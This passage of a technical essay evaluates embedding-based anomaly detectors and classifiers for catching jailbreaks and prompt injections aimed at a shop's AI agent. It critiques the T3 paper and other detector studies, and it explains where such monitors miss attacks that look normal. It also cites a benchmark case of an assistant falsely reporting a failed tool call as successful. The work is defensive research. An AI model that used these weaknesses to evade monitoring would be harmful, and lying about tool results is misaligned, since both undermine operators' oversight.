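A detector of this kind measures how unusual a prompt is, while the shop wants to know whether it is malicious. The argument for using one to find the other has three premises:

1. Legitimate prompts concentrate in one region of the embedding space, or in a few.
2. Malicious prompts have to leave that region in order to work.
3. The embedding model preserves the difference, so a prompt that leaves the region gets a distant embedding.

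If all three premises are true, malicious prompts are far from the baseline. Harmless prompts can be far from it too, so a distant prompt isn't necessarily malicious. Because attacks are so rare, the first premise has to hold for very nearly every harmless prompt. If even 1% of the shop's harmless prompts lay outside the region, they would outnumber the attacks by about 100 to one.

### Four combinations at the shop

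| Prompt | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Usual and harmless | "Has my parcel left the warehouse yet?" | It passes, correctly |
| Unusual and harmless | A question about whether the shop sponsors a football club | False alarm |
| Usual and malicious | A refund request for a parcel that did arrive | Missed attack |
| Unusual and malicious | A request for the addresses of everyone who ordered last week | The detector flags it, correctly |

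The dishonest refund request is a counterexample to the second premise. It can match an honest request word for word, and because an embedding depends only on the text, the two then get the same embedding and the same anomaly score. A better encoder or a cleaner baseline would not change this. One request is dishonest because the parcel arrived, which the shop can check in the courier's records.

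Similarly, the request for addresses would be just as unusual if the shop's marketing manager sent it through the same agent, but it may then be legitimate. Whether a prompt is malicious can depend on who sent it and what they are entitled to, neither of which is in the text.

The second premise is more plausible for some attacks than for others. A jailbreak usually has to depart from the plain wording of a request, because the model would refuse the plain version. An instruction hidden in a delivery note is unusual among delivery notes, whatever it asks for. Fraud, however, works best in ordinary language, so the premise is less plausible there. Tint also found that existing methods often perform poorly on prompts that look harmless.

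### The same gap in network security

Denning's 1987 model was based on the hypothesis that security violations show up as abnormal behaviour. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why network operators used anomaly detection so little after years of research. Part of their answer is that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at finding things that don't. A spam filter is trained on many examples of spam, while an anomaly detector has to recognise attacks after training only on normal activity.

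They also described a "semantic gap" between reporting that something is abnormal and telling an operator what it means. Part of the gap comes from local policy, since activity that is fine on a university network may break the rules at a company. An anomaly detector learns what usually happens on a network, which can differ from what the network's owner allows. Similarly, when the shop's detector reports an anomaly score of 0.4, staff still have to work out whether the customer wanted something forbidden or just something new.

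Sommer and Paxson advised researchers using anomaly detection to choose a narrow target, state which attacks they expect to find and why those attacks should look different, and examine what the detector picked up. For the shop, "find malicious prompts" is too broad a target. "Find requests that have nothing to do with orders" is narrower, and there is a clear reason to expect those requests to have embeddings far from those of past prompts.

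### The typicality argument

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly and colleagues make the strongest case for treating unusual prompts as dangerous. Their system, T3, checks whether a prompt looks like "typical safe usage" rather than whether it resembles a known attack.

The argument uses the idea of a typical set from information theory. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. The single most probable result of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but its chance is only about 0.003%. Most results have around 90 heads, and these make up the typical set. A prompt can likewise be atypical because it is either too close to the average of the safe prompts or too far from it.

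As evidence for the first premise, Ganguly and colleagues cite the thin shell that safe prompts formed around their mean. In their 1,024-dimensional space, the distances from the mean closely followed the distribution expected for data that vary independently and equally in every dimension. If the standard deviation in each dimension is 1, the distances average about √1024 = 32, with a standard deviation of only 0.7.

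This concentration is weak evidence for the overall argument because it comes from the number of dimensions, not from the safety of the prompts. Harmful prompts that varied in the same way would also form a thin shell around their own mean, and that shell could overlap with the shell of safe prompts. The paper bases its second premise on a general claim that adversarial prompts "must deviate from natural language patterns" to exploit a model's weaknesses. This claim needs to be tested in the experiments.

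### How T3 scores a prompt

T3 embeds each prompt with three encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-large-v2) and uses four features to describe the prompt's surroundings in each embedding space. The features come from a method that *FORTE* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) introduced for finding unusual images.

Let x₁, …, xₘ be the stored safe prompts and y a new prompt in a batch of n. Around each stored prompt xᵢ, T3 draws a ball that reaches its k-th nearest stored neighbour, at distance r(xᵢ). Around y, it draws a ball that reaches the k-th nearest of the other prompts in the batch, at distance s(y). With d for distance, the features are

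precision(y) = 1 if d(y, xᵢ) < r(xᵢ) for at least one i, and 0 otherwise

density(y) = (number of i for which d(y, xᵢ) < r(xᵢ))/(km)

recall(y) = (number of i for which d(y, xᵢ) < s(y))/m

coverage(y) = 1 if d(y, xᵢ) < s(y) for at least one i, and 0 otherwise

Precision indicates whether y is inside any stored prompt's ball, and density counts how many of these balls contain it. Recall is the share of stored prompts inside y's own ball, and coverage indicates whether that ball contains any. Precision and recall usually mean something different: the share of flags that are correct and the share of attacks that are caught.

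The three encoders give 12 numbers per prompt. T3 learns which combinations are normal by fitting either a mixture of bell curves or a one-class support vector machine to the numbers for safe prompts.

These features can help detect unusual prompts that the distance to the nearest neighbour misses. On average, a safe prompt lies inside k of the stored prompts' balls. A prompt at the centre of an ideal thin shell is closer to every stored prompt than most stored prompts are to one another, so it could lie inside nearly all the balls. T3 could flag it because its density would be far too high, whereas a nearest-neighbour score would rate it as very normal.

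### Two features that depend on other prompts

Recall and coverage use s(y), which depends on the other prompts in the batch. Suppose embeddings lie on a line, the stored prompts are at 0, 1 and 3, and k = 1. The batch contains a parcel question at 1.5 and a request for customers' addresses at 10. For the request, precision and density are both 0. Its nearest neighbour in the batch is the parcel question, 8.5 away. Only the stored prompt at 3 is within that distance of the request, so recall is 1/3 and coverage is 1.

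Now a second request for addresses arrives, at 10.1. This shrinks the first request's ball to a radius of 0.1, and recall and coverage both fall to 0. The first request now looks much more suspicious, although its text and the baseline haven't changed.

Neither recall nor coverage can by itself reveal a single attack among safe prompts. Suppose the n − 1 prompts in the batch other than y come from the same source as the stored ones. Any stored prompt and those n − 1 prompts are then n draws from one source, so the stored prompt is equally likely to hold any rank when they are ordered by distance from y. The chance that it is among the k closest is k/n, which is also the expected recall. Ganguly and colleagues use this symmetry to find the expected recall of a safe prompt, but the argument works wherever y lies. Recall and coverage therefore have the same distribution for a lone attack as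 for a safe prompt.

The paper's tests, by contrast, used whole collections of harmful prompts, so each prompt could have many similar ones nearby. In a comparison on four collections, FPR@95 was 0.1% to 1.6% with all four features and 0.1% to 3.9% with only recall and coverage. With only precision and density, which don't depend on the batch, it was 21% to 35%.

Most of T3's advantage in that comparison thus came from features that work only when several similar attacks arrive together. The shop receives two attacks among 20,000 prompts a day. If it scored prompts in batches of 32, both attacks would fall into the same batch about 0.16% of the time, and even then they might not be similar. The shop could instead score each live prompt in a batch filled with known safe prompts, but then recall and coverage would add almost nothing.

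T3 may still suit an operator who faces waves of similar attacks. Ganguly and colleagues built a live version that checks a model's output in batches of 32, and it added between 1.5% and 6% to running time. That test measured speed, so it doesn't show how well T3 detects a lone attack.

### Results on toxic text and harmful requests

The table gives AUROC on OffensEval, a collection of offensive posts, and on six collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks. The last column gives the highest AUROC among the safety classifiers and moderation services in the paper. The system that achieves it varies by row.

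| Collection | T3 with mixture model | T3 with support vector machine | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis distance | Best trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| AdvBench | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| HarmBench | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
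| BeaverTails | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| XSTest | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.84 |

T3 did very well on offensive posts and on AdvBench, whose harmful requests are mostly short and direct. It did much worse on XSTest, which was built around safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording. On four of the six collections of harmful requests, at least one classifier trained on harmful examples had a higher AUROC than either version of T3. Many of those classifiers give only a few distinct scores, which tends to lower their AUROC, so the comparison may favour T3.

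The simpler distances did far worse. Nearest neighbours had an AUROC below 0.5 on four of the six collections, meaning harmful requests tended to be closer to the safe prompts than other safe prompts were. Ganguly and colleagues also adapted nine older methods, most of them from image recognition, and seven of these also scored below 0.5 on AdvBench. This is probably because a short, clearly written instruction resembles the instructions in the safe collections, even when it asks for something harmful.

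These results contradict the second premise for plainly worded harmful requests, at least when distance is the measure. An operator can't fix this simply by reversing the score, because reversing Mahalanobis distance would raise its AUROC on AdvBench from 0.27 to 0.73 but lower it on OffensEval from 0.73 to 0.27. The shop can't tell which direction is right without examples of attacks.

#### Reading the error rates

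The paper's best FPR@95 is 2.0% on OffensEval and 15.8% on AdvBench. The paper defines this measure with harmful prompts as positive, but its figures seem to treat safe prompts as positive. In one test with 46 harmful and 250 safe prompts, the reported rate is 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46 but doesn't match any whole number out of 250. In another, with 600 harmful and 1,500 safe prompts, the rate is 22.17%, which is 133 out of 600 but doesn't match any whole number out of 1,500.

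The figures are therefore probably the share of harmful prompts that T3 misses when it flags 5% of safe ones. The same applies to this paper's rates for nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis distance, given in the section on distance. If so, T3 would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day at the shop and miss 15.8% of attacks like those in AdvBench. Under the paper's definition, it would miss 5% of these attacks and raise about 3,150 false alarms a day. Neither result is practical for a shop that receives two attacks a day.

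The low rate on OffensEval also depends on the embeddings. In further tests with larger encoders, of four and eight billion parameters, the better version of T3 had an FPR@95 of 31% and 28% respectively. T3 still beat the older methods by a wide margin in these tests, as Ganguly and colleagues point out, but its false positive rates were much higher than the headline result.

### Whether curation decides the outcome

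Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on HH-RLHF, a collection of paired replies from AI assistants in which people chose one reply and rejected the other. They treated the chosen replies as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. T3 and every other method they tried had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than guessing.

T3 succeeded in a test that sounds just as hard, using prompts from HILL, a jailbreak method that rephrases harmful requests as innocent-looking study questions. Fitted to 1,250 safe prompts from Dolly, T3 separated 46 HILL prompts from 250 other Dolly prompts with an AUROC of 0.98.

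Ganguly and colleagues attribute the difference to how the safe set was curated. HH-RLHF's chosen replies include a lot of toxic content, such as lists of swear words, so a detector fitted to them treats such content as normal. Dolly's prompts are safe, so harmful requests stand out from them. On this view, an operator who curates the safe set well can rely on typicality.

Curation is surely part of the answer, since any detector will accept what its baseline contains, but the two tests also differ in other ways. In HH-RLHF, both replies in a pair answer the same message and sometimes differ by a single word, and their cosine similarity was above 0.95. If every swear word were removed from the chosen replies, the two replies in each pair would still cover the same subject in much the same words. People also reject replies for being less helpful, so some of the "harmful" replies may be harmless.

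The paper's own safe set also casts doubt on this explanation. The main text lists three sources for it, but the appendix adds HH-RLHF as a fourth, with an equal share. If the appendix is right, a quarter of the safe set in the main tests came from the collection to which the paper attributes the failure, yet T3 still reached 0.99 on offensive posts. Contamination may do less damage when only a quarter of the safe set comes from HH-RLHF than when all of it does, but the result suggests that the close resemblance between safe and harmful replies mattered at least as much as contamination.

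The success on study questions is also less certain than it looks. Missing 2 of 46 requests is compatible with a true miss rate of about 0.5% to 15%. The safe and harmful prompts came from different sources, which can make them easier to separate for reasons unrelated to harm. A more informative test would compare the 46 requests with harmless study questions in the same style. If T3 flagged the harmless questions too, it would be detecting the style rather than the harmful purpose.

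Ganguly and colleagues conclude that such methods work when safe and harmful content occupy separate regions and fail when the regions overlap. Curating the baseline can move the boundary of the safe region, but it can't separate prompts whose embeddings overlap. If the shop removed refund requests from its baseline to catch dishonest ones, it would flag honest ones too. They recommend combining typicality with a model that reasons about intent in borderline cases. To help catch dishonest refund requests, that model would have to examine prompts that look typical as well as those T3 flags.

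At the other extreme, nearly every method did very well when the safe prompts were about mathematics and the others were about philosophy, literature or cooking. Sommer and Paxson recommended this kind of narrow target. A request to the shop's agent for a poem is easy to detect by distance because it is off topic, whether or not anyone means harm.

### What labels add

If malicious and harmless prompts occupied clearly separate regions of the embedding space, a classifier trained on labelled examples of both should easily tell them apart. Ayub and Majumdar (2024) tested this in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, using 467,057 different prompts from six public collections, of which 109,934 were malicious. They embedded every prompt with each of three encoders: OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, GTE-large and MiniLM.

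The researchers first projected the embeddings onto a plane using three methods and looked for separation by eye, but found no clear boundary between the two kinds of prompt. This does not rule out a boundary, because the two dimensions in the simplest projection captured only 24% to 27% of the variation, and a boundary could exist in the dimensions left out.

They then trained three types of classifier on 80% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. The area under the curve ranged from 0.61 for logistic regression on MiniLM embeddings to 0.76 for a random forest on OpenAI embeddings. A random forest combines many decision trees, so it can learn boundaries that are not straight.

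These values look too low given the best classifier's precision and recall, both about 0.87. The figures are consistent if the researchers computed the area from the classifier's yes-or-no answers and averaged precision and recall over both classes. In that case, the best classifier caught about 56% of malicious prompts and flagged about 4% of harmless ones. An area computed this way is usually lower than an AUROC based on graded scores, so these values wouldn't be directly comparable with T3's results.

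The embeddings contained useful information about malice, but extracting it required labels, which an anomaly detector doesn't have. Even with labels, the best classifier apparently missed more than two in five malicious prompts.

Later classifiers over embeddings did better, with 82% to 96% accuracy in the tests described in the first section, although their training and test prompts also came from the same collections. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses a stricter test that holds out each of 18 collections in turn from the classifier's training data. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* included types of attack in its tests that were missing from the training data. In those tests, logistic regression on general-purpose embeddings had an AUROC of only 0.62, while the best detector that used the protected model's own internal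 state averaged 0.986.

That difference concerns the third premise. A general-purpose embedding may not preserve what makes a prompt malicious, even if the model that receives the prompt does represent it. This information can also become weaker within a model. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) compared jailbreaks with known harmless and malicious prompts at each layer of a language model. In the early layers, which mostly represent words and phrases, the jailbreaks were closer to the malicious prompts. In deeper layers, which represent the prompt as a whole, they moved towards the harmless ones. An embedding also represents the prompt as a whole, so it may lose signs of an attack in the same way.

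### Harmless prompts that look unusual

Tests of the second and third premises count missed attacks. The first premise fails when harmless prompts lie far from the baseline, which can go unnoticed if a test includes only ordinary harmless prompts. For example, the AUROC of JailDAM, the image-and-text detector mentioned in the section on baselines, fell from 0.91 to 0.71 when *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* added unfamiliar harmless material, such as questions about medical images. JailDAM still caught about 95% of attacks, but it also flagged harmless material because it was unfamiliar, so the share of its flags that were correct fell from 95% to 57%.

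Harmless prompts on sensitive subjects are also hard to tell from harmful ones. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) separates harmful from safe prompts by trends in a model's uncertainty, measured within a single intermediate layer. The separation was less clear when the safe prompts were about subjects such as drugs or crime than when they were routine requests. According to the paper, the likely reason is that a model processes these borderline prompts much like harmful ones.

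T3 had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93 on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse and toxic prompts that they should refuse. But Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 for this test to 3,500 of OR-Bench's own harmless prompts. The result shows that T3 can learn to accept a sensitive kind of prompt from thousands of examples, but not how it treats a kind that is new to it. In another test, on WildGuardMix, they counted a prompt as harmful if it was labelled either "harmful" or "adversarial". They therefore expected T3 to flag harmless prompts written in the style of an attack, which assumes the link between unusual and malicious prompts that the test should examine.

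#### Comparing distances to harmless and malicious prompts

The repair in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* adds examples of attacks and compares two distances:

score = (distance to the k-th nearest harmless prompt) − (distance to the k-th nearest malicious prompt)

Suppose the football question is at a distance of 0.9 from both the shop's past prompts and a set of known attacks. Its score is 0, although a detector that used only past prompts would rate it as very unusual. If the request for addresses is at a distance of 1.0 from past prompts and 0.2 from known attacks, its score is 0.8, so a threshold of 0.5 flags only the request for addresses.

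Applying this idea to JailDAM raised its AUROC from 0.79 to 0.92 in a mixed test. The share of attacks it caught rose from 71% to 93%, while its false positive rate fell from 27% to 24%. But the change loses some of the original appeal of anomaly detection, because a new kind of attack that is 0.9 from both sets scores 0, just like the football question. The researchers found that their own detectors failed on attacks spread over several turns when the training data contained no examples of them, though adding five to ten examples greatly improved the results.

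#### Adding an anomaly detector to a classifier

An operator can instead use a classifier to flag prompts that look harmful and a separate anomaly detector to flag prompts that look new. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers on conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, insecure code and lies about tool calls. It then tested how many of these failures the classifiers caught at a low false positive rate.

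On average, a classifier alone caught 39% of failures. Adding Mahalanobis distance and perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, raised this to 45%. Using a classifier with 20 times as many parameters gave a smaller gain. This is good evidence that unfamiliarity carries some information that a trained classifier lacks, although the combined system still missed more than half of the failures. The system computed its distances from a model's internal activations for both prompts and replies, so a detector that uses only prompt embeddings might gain less.

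Feng and colleagues acknowledge that many unusual situations are safe. Their benchmark includes 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili to measure false alarms. They suggest adding harmless anomalies to the training data so that these stop being unusual, much as the shop's staff can approve the first gift-card question. They also accept that extra false alarms may be worthwhile where missing a failure would be catastrophic.

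In one example, every tool call in the training data succeeds. In the test, a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The classifier labels the conversation safe, while the anomaly detector flags it because the error message is new. The message would have been just as new if the assistant had reported the error honestly, so the detector could well have flagged that conversation too.

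## How detectors are tested and why scores mislead

Researchers usually test a detector on harmless prompts from some public datasets and malicious prompts from others. They report one AUROC, which measures how well the detector's scores separate the two groups. But the groups often differ in more than malice, for example in authorship, length, layout or subject, and a detector that responds to any of these differences can get a high AUROC.

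### A high score from email layout

Suppose the shop tests a detector on 100 harmless messages that customers typed into its web form and 100 attacks from a public collection of emails. 98 of the attacks have a subject line, and so do two of the harmless messages, because the customers pasted in an email. A program that only checks for a subject line, scoring a text 1 if it has one and 0 if it doesn't, ranks a random attack above a random harmless message 96% of the time (0.98 × 0.98). Nearly all the other pairs are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is 0.98.

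The program ignores the requests in the messages. In live use, customers and attackers would type into the same web form, so the program's AUROC would fall to about 0.5. It would also flag any customer who pasted in an email from the courier. A detector based on embeddings can fail in the same way, because embeddings reflect layout and style as well as subject.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found a similar problem in classifiers trained on language models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. The researchers then replaced the harmful part of each malicious prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers still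 flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions. When the researchers reworded some of these harmless questions, the classifiers flagged at most 17% of them, so they had apparently learned the form of the questions more than the harm in them. A much simpler classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on the original test.

### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

*When Benchmarks Lie*, by Max Fomin of the security company Zenity, measures how much a conventional test can overstate performance on new data. Fomin collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, of which 47% were malicious. They included harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections in emails and tool results, and harmless material such as Enron emails. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones, so any feature that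 identifies one of these eleven datasets also identifies the correct label for its prompts.

The main classifier was a logistic regression on activations. In the conventional test, Fomin split the prompts at random into five parts, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each part. Every dataset therefore contributed to both training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, Fomin instead trained the classifier on all datasets except one, tested it on the missing one, and repeated this for each dataset. The table gives the AUROC under both methods.

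| Language model | Conventional test | Leave-one-dataset-out | Reported gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The AUROCs in the last row imply a gap of about 16.9 points, so one of its figures is slightly off.

The Enron results resemble the example of the web form. The Llama classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of test emails when its training data included other Enron emails and 17.4% when it didn't, though the two figures come from different samples. Without the Enron emails, the training data still contained malicious emails from other datasets, so the classifier may have treated email layout as a sign of an attack. The Llama classifier caught 98.9% of the injections in the InjecAgent dataset without having trained on it, but the equivalent classifier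 for the smallest Qwen model caught none.

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. This classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into many features, only a few of which are active for any given prompt. With the raw activations that the main classifier used, accuracy was 89.1%.

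Seven standard fixes did not close the gap. Fomin tested the last one in the table on Gemma and the others on Llama.

| Fix | Change in leave-one-dataset-out result, points |
|---|---|
| Train the classifier to hide which dataset a prompt came from | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| Do the same more mildly | −0.5 |
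| Balance the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance harmless and malicious prompts | 0.0 |
| Remove 22 features that depend on particular datasets | +0.7 |

Removing the 16 directions that identify a dataset raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one collection of malicious emails but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference on average. The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to carry some information about attacks too, which would explain why removing them can lower accuracy.

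These results don't prove that shortcuts caused the gap, and Fomin doesn't claim they did. Removing the 14 shortcut features Fomin identified for Llama barely changed the AUROC. Holding out a dataset can also remove the only training examples of a particular attack, which makes the task harder even for a classifier that uses no shortcuts. Single-class datasets can't explain the whole gap either, because the gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mixed harmless and malicious prompts.

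### What carries over to distance from a baseline

Fomin studied classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, whereas the shop's detector measures distances between text embeddings. The detector learns only from harmless prompts, so it can't learn to associate a certain layout with attacks. Holding out a malicious dataset would not change the detector, so in this one respect the conventional test is already a fair test of unfamiliar attacks.

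The problem arises when the baseline and the harmless test prompts come from the same datasets and the attacks come from others, because the detector then only has to recognise the familiar datasets. Fomin found that text embeddings also carry information about their source, with an average similarity of 0.635 within a dataset and 0.545 across datasets. The shop would therefore learn more by removing one harmless source from the baseline, such as all pasted emails, and counting how many ordinary emails the detector then flags. A test of this kind produced the drop in JailDAM's AUROC on unfamiliar harmless material described in the previous section.

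Differences between sources may affect a distance detector more than a classifier. A classifier trained on both harmless and malicious emails can learn to ignore email layout, but a distance reflects every difference the embedding preserves.

The size of the gap does not apply to the shop's detector. The most similar method in *When Benchmarks Lie* compares a prompt's Mahalanobis distances to the centres of the harmless and malicious training prompts, so unlike the shop's detector it uses malicious examples. Its accuracy in the leave-one-dataset-out test was 76.0%, compared with 81.8% for logistic regression. It flagged fewer harmless prompts than logistic regression in all five harmless datasets (7.3% of Enron emails, for example), but caught only 34% of the attacks in one email collection, where logistic regression caught 71%. Fomin gives no conventional score for this method, so its gap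 is unknown. The failure of the fixes doesn't apply directly to the shop's detector either, because most of them change how a classifier is trained.

### The source objection to T3

In most tests of T3, the typicality detector from the previous section, the harmless prompts come from the same instruction collections as its baseline, while the harmful texts come from elsewhere.

| Test of T3 | Harmless texts | Harmful texts | Could source alone separate them? |
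|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity and hate speech | Instructions | Mostly social media posts and online comments | Easily |
| Fourteen languages | OpenAssistant prompts | A multilingual collection of toxic text | Easily |
| Code and human resources | Instructions | Requests from PolyGuard, a separate benchmark | Probably |
| AdvBench | Instructions | Harmful instructions from one collection | To some extent |
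| OR-Bench | Prompts from OR-Bench | Prompts from OR-Bench | Less easily |
| HH-RLHF | Replies from HH-RLHF | Replies from HH-RLHF | Hardly |

The objection is most serious for T3's best results, which are on toxicity and hate speech. Offensive tweets differ from instructions in tone, length and punctuation, but so do tweets about the weather. If T3 flagged both kinds of tweet, its AUROC on offensive tweets would still be close to 1, but it would be useless for moderating tweets. Ganguly and colleagues could test whether it flags both by scoring inoffensive tweets at the same threshold.

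The language results have the same weakness. One version of T3 had an AUROC between 0.977 and 0.982 in all 14 languages, which the paper attributes to a sign of harm that doesn't depend on language. But differences between the sources of the harmful and harmless texts could also explain the scores, because they would survive translation. The test had no matched harmless texts in each language, so it can't show whether the detector would flag a harmless question in Korean.

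The researchers took the safe prompts from their usual collections, even though WildGuardMix also includes harmless prompts. Using those would have removed much of the difference in source between the safe and harmful prompts. The researchers reported an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90.

The two features that depend on the rest of the batch may make T3 especially sensitive to which dataset a text comes from. Texts from one dataset tend to be close together, so a batch of tweets could shift these features whether or not the tweets were offensive. The comparison with trained classifiers also favors T3, because only T3 learned from the collections that supplied the harmless test prompts. This may explain part of the reduction in false positives, which the paper reports as up to 40-fold.

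Other results are more reliable. The OR-Bench result is probably the best evidence that T3 detects harm, although the harmless and toxic prompts came from different subsets of the benchmark. The near-chance result on HH-RLHF and the running-time measurements also remain valid. T3's highest scores could come from detecting harm or only from recognising which source a prompt came from.

### A fair test for one agent

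The shop can avoid most of these problems by taking both kinds of test text from its own agent's work. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) shows how to do this for tool results. Liu repeated the tool calls that solve the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, without running a language model, and got 339 results that were certain to be harmless. Liu then inserted attacks into the data the tools read, repeated the calls, and labelled any result that changed as injected. The harmless and injected results therefore had the same format and largely the same content.

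At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections in BIPIA, an older benchmark, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data had included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Across the methods tested, rankings on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.01). Rankings by false positive rate were more stable, with a correlation of 0.67 between AgentDojo and a benchmark of customer-service agents. Tests on another agent may therefore give the shop a rough idea of which detectors raise many false alarms, but a poor idea of which ones catch attacks.

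#### Harmless prompts from a later period

The shop could build its baseline with prompts from January to June, set the threshold on July's prompts and test the detector on those from August to October. A random split would make the test too easy, because prompts from the same week, and sometimes from the same customer, would appear in both the baseline and the test set.

The test period should include a legitimate new task, such as the launch of gift cards. The shop should report the launch week separately, because a long average can hide the false alarms the new task causes. If gift card questions raise the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1.1% that week, the average over ten equally busy weeks is still only 0.2%. The shop should also record how quickly false alarms fall once staff approve the first questions.

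A test of a detector should also count the customers affected by false alarms. Liu found that PIGuard, at its default threshold, flagged 29.5% of harmless tool results, including one that only confirmed a password change. These false alarms would have stopped 59.8% of tasks. The share of tasks is higher because a task usually needs several results.

#### Malicious prompts that match

For each malicious test prompt, the shop needs a harmless one with the same topic, length and format. It could pair a request to send every customer's invoice to a new address with a request to send one customer's invoice there. To test for injections, staff can make two copies of each of several real delivery notes, adding an unwanted instruction to one copy and an ordinary sentence of the same length to the other. If the detector flags both kinds of copy equally often, it is reacting to any added sentence rather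 than to the instruction.

Matching makes the test harder than live use if many real attacks are off topic, so the shop should also report results on unmatched attacks separately. Neither result estimates the share of attacks the shop will catch in practice unless the test has the same mix of attacks as live traffic.

To find differences that the matching missed, the shop can try to separate the two sets using only length, line breaks and punctuation. If this works nearly as well as the detector, the detector's score may have little to do with malice. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a company's evaluation of its own detector, also checks whether scores rise with length and treats a correlation above 0.3 as a warning. Another of the paper's checks is less useful. It compares the detector's existing predictions with randomly shuffled labels and takes a chance-level result as evidence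 that no information leaked from the training data. Even a detector that had memorised the whole test would get that result. Finding a leak this way would require retraining the detector on the shuffled labels.

#### Results by attack type at a low false positive rate

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones the shop could never use. If every attack scores higher than 92% of harmless prompts but lower than the other 8%, the AUROC is 0.92, and a threshold with a 5% false positive rate catches nothing. Tehabsim and colleagues found an almost identical case on Llama 3, where a detector had an AUROC of 0.918 for one kind of jailbreak but caught only 0.2% of those prompts at a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless ones. *PromptShield* (2025) reports a similar problem with Meta's PromptGuard, which caught 12.8% of injections at a false positive rate of about 1%.

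The shop should therefore fix one threshold in advance, aiming for a false positive rate it can handle, such as 0.1%, and report what share of each kind of attack the detector catches. With only a single average, the shop could overlook a kind of attack that the detector misses completely.

The choice of stored examples can matter as much as the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues tested one detector on a fixed set of prompts and resampled only its stored examples. On the model Mistral, the detector caught anywhere from 0% to 100% of one kind of jailbreak, depending on the sample. It stores malicious examples as well as harmless ones, so a baseline of only harmless prompts may be more stable. The shop can check this by rebuilding its baseline from several random samples and reporting the range of results.

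### How many prompts a test needs

To conclude with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, the shop needs to test the detector on about 3,000 independent harmless prompts and get no false alarms. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of no false alarms in n prompts would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 2,995. Even a detector with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would pass this test only 22% of the time.

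Measuring the rate takes more prompts. The table shows the 95% confidence interval when exactly one harmless prompt in a thousand triggers an alarm.

| Harmless prompts | False alarms | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.02% to 0.29% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| 40,000 | 40 | 0.07% to 0.14% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% |

The shop can reasonably aim for 40,000 prompts. It receives that many in two days, but should sample them from the whole test period. Staff only have to read the prompts the detector flags, because attacks are so rare that nearly all the others are harmless. An agent that receives five prompts a day would need 600 days to collect even 3,000, so its operator may have to accept a rougher estimate or a less ambitious target.

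These intervals assume that prompts are independent. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) warns that treating near-copies as independent overstates precision. If the 40,000 prompts consisted of 4,000 groups of ten near-copies, and the detector gave the same result for every prompt in a group, the 40 false alarms would come from four groups, and the interval would widen to 0.03% to 0.26%.

One remedy is the bootstrap. The shop draws whole groups at random, with replacement, until it has as many groups as before, and recalculates the false positive rate. It repeats this a thousand times or more and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The method fails if the test produced no false alarms, because every resample will also have none and the interval will run from zero to zero. In that case, an upper limit of about 3 divided by the number of independent groups is a better choice.

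The shop also needs to test enough attacks of each kind. If its detector catches 18 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from 68% to 99%. If it catches 90 out of 100, the interval narrows to between 82% and 95%. Both intervals apply only to attacks like those in the test. Liu treats detection rates on such fixed attacks as upper bounds, because an attacker who adapts to the detector could lower them.

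## Attackers who try to look normal

Most of the detection rates in the previous sections were measured on attacks that did not change in response to the detector. Real attackers may adapt, and their success depends on what they know.

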